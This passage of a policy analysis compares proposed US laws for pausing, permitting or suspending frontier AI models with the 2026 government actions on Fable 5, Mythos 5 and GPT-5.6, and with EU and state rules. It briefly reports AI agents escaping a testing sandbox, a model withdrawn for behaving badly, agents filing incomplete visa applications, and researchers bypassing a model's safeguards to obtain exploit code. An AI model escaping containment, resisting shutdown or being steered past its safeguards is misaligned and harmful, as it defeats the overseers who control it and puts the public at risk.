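The default rule matters most when the reviewer is understaffed. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year to an agency with two teams that each take 60 days to review a model. The agency can finish about 12 reviews a year. If silence counts as approval, the other 18 models go on sale without a completed review. If silence counts as refusal, they join a queue, and by the end of the first year a new applicant can expect to wait about 18 months.

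Hiring three more teams would solve the problem under either rule. But developers would lobby for the agency's budget only if a permit were refused when the agency didn't respond. If the permit were approved instead, developers would benefit from an understaffed agency.

Approval by default also rewards a developer for submitting a confusing application, because the days the reviewer spends asking questions count toward the deadline. A legislature can prevent this by letting the reviewer pause the deadline until the application is complete. Frances Kelsey did roughly this with thalidomide when she kept declaring the application incomplete. The law then needs to limit how often the reviewer can pause the deadline, because otherwise the reviewer could block a permit indefinitely without giving reasons.

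The burden of proof, often treated as the main difference between a permit and an emergency power, determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. How much proof the law demands can matter more. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model would seriously help someone make a weapon. The developer wins if the government must show that the model is probably dangerous, but also if the developer must show that it is probably safe, because a 70% chance of safety is enough. Shifting the burden to the developer would change this result only if the law also demanded more certainty, such as a 99% chance of safety.

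### Bills that make developers wait

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would go furthest, imposing an open-ended pause on advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Today's best models already match people at many kinds of written work, so a strict regulator could argue that the ban covers products now on sale.

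S. 2938, the 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, has a narrower definition. It requires a superintelligence to be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people in *most* domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The bill uses the term only to define what officials would study, so an error in the definition would do less damage than in a bill with prison penalties.

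The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold comes from The Standard's report on the House bill, and the sponsors' summary doesn't mention it. A threshold that low, a tenth of the one in S. 2938, would stop work on many models well behind the frontier.

The new agency would monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as bypassing a shutdown command. It would also have to approve advanced models before deployment, but the summary mentions no deadline for these reviews and no appeal process. A developer could therefore wait for the pause to end and then wait indefinitely for a decision on its model.

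In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office argues that the companies admit they don't fully understand their systems and have broken their promises to stop. It cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. This is a good argument for outside control of dangerous training, but it doesn't show that every model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations needs to stop.

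A complete pause could also block safety work. If developers can't modify or fine-tune a covered model, as The Standard reported, they can't train it to refuse dangerous requests or fix its flaws. The bill would need an exception for repairs, and officials would have to distinguish repairs from upgrades.

The penalties are the harshest of any proposal. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. These penalties might deter a secret training run, but they would be hard to use against a company that miscounted its operations by 10%, so the agency would also need smaller fines.

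The American AI Security Act is much closer to an ordinary permit. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or a substantially modified version of it. The developer would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department and the NSA.

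The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. It would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so a recommendation to add a filter would work as a condition and a recommendation not to release as a refusal. But if the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

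Gottheimer's main argument is that voluntary testing is too weak. When Trump signed the June executive order, the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) said that the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". He also believes that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He tells those who fear the bill would slow the industry that it isn't about stopping AI, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported. The fixed deadline supports this claim, since no developer would lose more than 60 days unless the NSA found something to fix.

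The bill's bigger weakness is its limited coverage. Like any review tied to release, it wouldn't have covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Its list of dangers also focuses on what a person could do with a model, so it's unclear whether the NSA could object to one like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped because the model itself behaved badly.

S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, resembles a permit. The text in AGORA bars anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless they take part in an Energy Department testing programme and supply what the department asks for, which can include the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refuses faces a minimum fine of $1 million a day, whereas most AI bills set a maximum.

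However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet to pass. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the text gives it no power to refuse release because of that report. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release its model immediately after a report that found severe risks.

The bill also doesn't make clear how much a developer must do before it can launch. If "participate" means signing up and answering requests, the bill would hardly delay a launch. If it means finishing the tests, the department could block a model indefinitely by not finishing them, since the bill contains no deadline or appeal. The Energy Department would probably define the term by rule or in guidance, and a developer that objected to the definition would probably sue.

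The sponsors designed the programme mainly to collect evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This lets legislators learn what the tests can detect before they give regulators the power to block a model based on the results. But gathering the weights of every leading model in one department would give foreign spies a very attractive target.

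A legislature could also build the later stages into the law at the start. The policy researcher Akash Wasil favours a phased move from notification to pre-approval, and the campaign group ControlAI favours licences in tiers. In a phased system, a developer might only have to report a large training run in the first year, submit to tests in the second, and get approval from the third. Reviewers would have time to hire staff and practise before their mistakes could block a developer. In a tiered system, a modest model might need a simple licence while a frontier model needed a full review. Phasing gives up some protection in the early years, which is a serious drawback if the most dangerous models arrive before the final phase begins.

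### Bills that let developers go ahead

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) relies on reports, audits and emergency orders. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it, even if better algorithms let smaller models do the same damage.

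The bill bars a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a permit, but nobody has to approve the statement, which mostly lists the company's owners, offices and contacts. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, at most about 1% of what these companies spend on AI per day.

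Before or at launch, the developer must publish a report on the model, including its risk assessments. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. Stolen weights and loss of control count, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reads loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but if that reading is right, OpenAI would have had to report its agent's escape in May.

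A report alone doesn't halt a model. The Secretary of Commerce must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping with a weapon, by escaping control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The essay objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

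The Secretary's power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the Secretary could argue that a model on sale today creates a foreseeable risk today, even if nobody has started planning an attack. A court might instead read "imminent" in its everyday sense and expect evidence that an attack was about to happen. A developer deciding whether to release a doubtful model would want to know which reading applies.

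The Secretary can act in two steps, first with a provisional order on preliminary evidence and then with a final order after a written finding. Before a provisional order, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. If the developer waits as long as it can before asking for a hearing, the timetable looks like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
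| 0 | The developer receives a provisional order and stops the work |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on that request |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

If a developer asks on day 1, a ruling is due by day 31 and the provisional order lapses by day 38. Asking early therefore saves at least a week. The Secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The order must also list the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer has met them. The order is therefore a conditional pause with a much clearer end than the one Sanders and Casar propose.

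At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than showing that something is probably true. If courts borrowed that meaning, the 30% chance in the earlier example might be enough to stop a model, even though the government bears the burden of proof.

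No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days on weak evidence, let the order lapse and never have to defend that evidence to a judge, though the bill does stop the Secretary from repeating the order on the same facts. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order normally stays in force during the case, and the court can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

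Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. Covering later models would stop a developer from using distillation to get around the order.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but an official might avoid the rule by giving a different reason for the restriction. The rule could also disable other safety laws. For example, if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act too, Homeland Security couldn't use its new power against an imminent catastrophic risk unless that act expressly referred to the emergency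 section of the FRONTIER Act.

Private auditors would judge the largest developers' safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test can be too easy to pass. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would have halved the risk and prevented $5 billion of expected harm.

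Supporters like the bill partly because it leaves most companies alone. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte promises developers clear rules, and Florida Republican Scott Franklin stresses that start-ups escape the heavier duties. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that only the largest developers would have an auditor judge whether their safety practices are adequate, while the next tier would only need to show that they follow their own plans. The Alliance for a Better Future praised the emergency power in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

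Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have written CAISI into law, with a director in charge of evaluating AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill that followed creates an under secretary for AI security but doesn't require government testing before release.

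The other disputed provision would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of this kind of law. Developers would get one set of rules, but if the federal auditors proved weak, no state could require better ones.

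The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create a simpler emergency power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow a dangerous model instead of shutting it down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The department would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

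Its most useful provision may be the requirement that developers maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, though this wouldn't work on models whose weights have been published. The FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly require this ability, so a company could receive an emergency order and have no quick way to obey it.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The harm threshold is almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but a judge would make the decision. Because federal judges have life tenure and don't take orders from the president, it would be harder to punish a company for its politics.

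A judge may also know nothing about AI and would have to rely on experts from both sides, and the developer's experts would probably be better paid. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the evidence is clear, but early evidence about AI models is usually unclear, which makes the decision harder. The proposal also comes from Anthropic, a company the law would govern. That is a reason to read it carefully, though the compulsory risk assessments Anthropic says it wants would place a burden on the company.

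### One model under three laws

The three approaches give different results when tests can't determine whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a large American developer finishes a model called Heron, trained with 3×10<sup>26</sup> operations, and wants to release it on 1 March.

The developer has tested Heron with 80 novices, using a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen. Ten of the 40 with Heron's help succeeded, compared with five of the 40 without it. Heron may have doubled the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +29 percentage points, so it may also have made no difference. A study with 150 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. It starts on 1 March and takes 12 weeks, so the results are due on 24 May.

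Under the American AI Security Act, Heron would stay off the market while the NSA examines it. With the extension, the NSA would have until 30 April, more than three weeks before the study ends. It could recommend that only verified laboratories get detailed biology answers until the study is finished, and the developer would generally have to agree before launching. The NSA wouldn't have to prove that Heron helps people make weapons. If the NSA missed the deadline, however, the developer could launch Heron without restrictions.

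Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron goes on sale on 1 March with the novice study in its published report. Suppose the developer's auditor decides on 11 March that the study's result reveals an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditor must tell the Secretary of Commerce by 14 March, and the Secretary could issue a provisional order the next day. The developer would probably argue that the information was already in textbooks, because the bill doesn't cover risks posed by answers that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form. Commerce could reply that Heron's help in fixing failed experiments isn't in any textbook.

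To keep Heron off the market after 29 April, the Secretary would need to make a final finding without the larger study's results. A final order issued on 28 April would last until 27 July, so the results would arrive while the order was in force. If they showed that Heron made no difference, the developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. If they showed a difference, the Secretary would have much better grounds for renewing the order.

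Anthropic's draft would also let Heron go on sale on 1 March. The Commerce Department could go to court that week, but it would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent using a study whose results are consistent with no effect. It would probably either lose or wait for the larger study before suing, and by then the public would have had Heron for 12 weeks.

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
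|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Waiting | On sale | On sale |
| 1 May, if officials act | On sale with restrictions, or refused | Possibly suspended | Probably on sale |
| 1 May, if officials do nothing | On sale | On sale | On sale |
| After 24 May, if the larger study shows real help | Still on sale unless another law applies | The Secretary can suspend it | Commerce can ask a judge to halt it |

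If officials do nothing, all three laws have the same result by 1 May. The permit's advantage depends on an NSA that finishes on time. The permit requirement also covers only first releases and substantial changes, so bad news on 24 May wouldn't by itself require a new review of Heron. A law that combined advance review with an emergency power would cover both dates.

The differences are much larger if the developer wants to publish Heron's weights. The NSA could object before anyone could download them. An emergency order on 15 March would bind the developer and people who knowingly worked with the developer, but by then strangers would have been downloading the model for two weeks.

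### Challenges in court

Developers would probably challenge a permit as a restraint on speech. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system partly because exhibitors had to challenge a refusal themselves. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law doesn't protect the film.

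If releasing a model counted as speech in that sense, the American AI Security Act would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because the developer has to satisfy the NSA. Anthropic's draft would be much less vulnerable because it puts the burden on the government, as *Freedman* requires. The FRONTIER Act falls between them because it puts a burden on the government but allows up to 45 days before a court can examine the evidence.

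A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, which no human can read, and access to a model through a website looks more like a service than a publication. The government could also argue that it is regulating what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than any opinion it expresses. No court has settled how these arguments apply to a frontier permit. Developers probably have their best chance of winning when they publish the weights, but that is also the kind of release nobody can reverse.

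The government can often use an emergency order to stop a business before giving it a hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public. But under that law, the mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary 30 days, so a developer could reasonably argue that it should get an answer sooner.

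The Sanders and Casar pause could also lead to claims for compensation, since developers would own very expensive models that they couldn't use. The closest precedent favours the government. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled on two building bans around Lake Tahoe, which had lasted 32 months in total, and held that a temporary ban doesn't automatically require compensation. Judges must look at the circumstances of each case, and an unusually long pause would help the developers' case. The bill's definition of superintelligence may be easier to challenge, because a criminal law has to tell people clearly what it forbids.

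### Prospects after the midterm elections

All of these federal bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. An earlier permit bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, expired with the previous Congress. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

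The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, with no action since its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan was revising it in November and may go ahead without Obernolte. The American AI Security Act went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence, but too late in the session to have much chance of passing.

From January, the new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and votes on these bills. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump might well veto a permit law, given the disclaimer in his June order. So Republican support will matter at least as much as the Democratic majorities.

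An emergency power seems more likely to pass than a permit requirement. Members of both parties have sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and the planned SAFE AI Act would include an emergency power too. Obernolte's Republican co-sponsors could tell voters that they had left developers free to launch. Still, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill shows that a permit requirement can also attract a Republican if it is short, limited to national security and no longer applies when the government is late. Gottheimer said at the Punchbowl News event in November that the next Congress could start with national security and critical infrastructure.

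## How governments have held models back without a permit law

The United States government can keep a model off the market without a new law. In June 2026, the Trump administration did so twice in two weeks, first with an export rule and then with a request, while insisting that no one needs permission to release a model.

### The order of 2 June

An early draft of Executive Order 14409 would have made government review compulsory, and a draft that President Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order he signed on 2 June makes review voluntary and shortens the government's access to 30 days.

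Under the order the White House published, the NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unfinished model is covered and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access after the government does. The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details.

The order's promise not to create a licensing requirement applies only to its section on frontier models. Another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer couldn't sue if officials kept its model for 40 days. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the provision on trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

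### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Decoder, relying on a report in The Information, says officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its release plans.

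Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

An export rule can affect a product inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce regularly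 sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security considers the breadth of this one unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls this way. Anthropic complied with the directive the same day. If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the company might have had an argument in court, because finding software flaws is only loosely related to building a weapon of mass destruction.

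Anthropic says the letter didn't explain the security concern and that officials described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

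If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used a different model. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that the problem was minor, but the government published no findings of its own, so outsiders have only the company's account.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

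The classifier is unrelated to nationality, and foreigners regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The directive's lasting effect may be Anthropic's promises to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for official research. According to DW, a letter seen by Reuters listed these commitments as the reason for lifting the restrictions.

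### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance.

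The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. These accounts describe quite different amounts of government control, because a company that only tells officials who its partners are still chooses them.

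The administration reportedly wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

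CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead on 7 July, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. A list of those changes would be the best evidence on whether the wait made the model safer.

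### The framework nobody published

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework that the June order called for, but wouldn't disclose its contents. The order classifies the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, and other invited companies saw the final version the next day.

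Sources briefed on the framework described parts of it to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. In September a source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

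The framework's exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. The government can order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, but nobody can recall published weights, so checking before release would be most valuable for open models.

Secrecy also favours the companies that helped to write the rules. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published. A start-up that can't find out whether its model is covered doesn't know whether to allow for a 30-day wait when promising investors a launch date.

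The government could publish a threshold without revealing its tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules for encryption have long stated which key lengths they cover, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests a public threshold based on computation or capability, with secret tests for the models that meet it.

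### What was missing

A working permit regime needs a published threshold, evidence, stated reasons, a deadline, equal treatment and a way to appeal. The three arrangements of summer 2026 mostly lacked these.

| | June order and August framework | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Classified | None stated | None stated |
| Evidence | Classified hacking tests | A report of one bypass, which officials described verbally | OpenAI's tests, then CAISI's |
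| Reasons | Any duty to give them is unpublished | National security, without details | Security concerns, according to press reports |
| Deadline | 30 days, but no court will enforce it | None; it lasted 18 days | None; it lasted 13 days |
| Equal treatment | Open models exempt, and some companies can't read the rules | Two models from one company | One company's models |
| Appeal | None in the order | Very limited | Nothing to appeal, because OpenAI agreed |

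Companies can usually ask a court to overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from that kind of review. If Commerce relied on that law, Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that the evidence was poor.

Whether the government treated Anthropic fairly is less clear. On 22 June, while Fable 5 was off the market, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber whose abilities rivalled those of Mythos. It drew far less political reaction, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI was aiming that model at security companies and researchers, which might explain why it was treated differently from Fable 5, but not from Mythos 5, which also went only to selected partners. Anthropic was also in a legal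 fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. But the administration restricted OpenAI's next model on 26 June, so it wasn't only punishing Anthropic.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. In its view, the president now sets the standards for new models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public can have them, all without a law from Congress. It worries that a president could use that control to, for example, let the Republican National Committee become a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, without outsiders knowing.

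The administration denies that it approves model releases. A White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. In June the White House had also denied that it was overseeing AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

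The US export directive on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was a permit requirement in the ordinary sense, although it covered two models and began after their release. While it was in force, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access. The letter ending it stated that "a license is no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

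Calling the process voluntary is more defensible for GPT-5.6, because no known order compelled OpenAI to wait. Nobody will know how voluntary the process is until a company turns down a request.

The government may still have had sound reasons to act. Mythos had shown in April that one model could find thousands of software flaws, and Anthropic was offering a version of its successor to the public. An official who hears on a Friday that someone has got past the safeguards can't know by that evening whether the bypass is trivial. If it is serious, waiting two weeks to find out could do great harm, whereas an 18-day suspension mostly costs one company some revenue and inconveniences its customers. The delay to GPT-5.6 was shorter, and it gave CAISI and selected security teams time with the model before its public release. De Mooy thinks security review before release is reasonable in principle,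 and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

This argument supports a brief emergency suspension better than it supports the way the government ran this one. Officials could have tried the Amazon technique on a few other models within days, but the directive apparently didn't require them to. If every bypass that let a model do routine security work led to a recall, developers could keep hardly any frontier models on sale.

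The critics want the government to keep the power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. While protesting against the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The bills now before Congress differ over whether that process should start before or after release.

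### What European law allows

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can ultimately take a model off the European market.

The Commission would normally begin by asking the developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must provide access, which can include the source code.

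The Commission may then discuss remedies with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding. It can also require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the Commission, or breaks the Act's other rules for these models, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million.

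A developer must tell the Commission about a model that passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but it needn't wait for a reply before launching, so this is still not prior approval. If the Commission is short of staff, the model stays on sale. The rules are also written for models on the European market, so they do little about a model that a company uses only internally. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

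The European procedure supplies most of what the American directive lacked. The compute threshold is public. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. The developer can also challenge the decision in court. Had the Amazon report gone through this procedure, Anthropic could have shown, before losing any customers, that other models did the same thing. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as American officials feared, people would have been exposed to it during those ten days unless the Commission had invoked urgency.

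### What state laws allow

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But the law has no procedure for holding a model back, so a developer that honestly reported an alarming test result could release the model the same day.

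New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This wasn't a permit requirement, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the attorney general would have had to sue afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety plans, model reports and prompt notice of incidents. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the state can't bar a release under the law. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 don't give that state the power to bar a release either.

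### The White House accord and the task forces

Trump met AI executives on 29 September, and their companies signed a White House accord on the responsibilities of frontier developers. Its promises are voluntary, including the one to hire external auditors by the end of December. Trump called them "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. A company that broke them would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, though after June a developer might take that displeasure seriously.

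On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Clayton wants the group to settle how companies report incidents, and cites Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Under its charter, the group will reportedly consider whether developers should have a legal duty to report hacking, security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do.

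In November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own, which will try to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI. Neither task force has any announced power to approve a model. Trahan objects that Clayton's task force has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Gottheimer questions whether it will produce concrete protections. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report to the president, so its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, a month into the new Congress.

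## Pauses by AI companies

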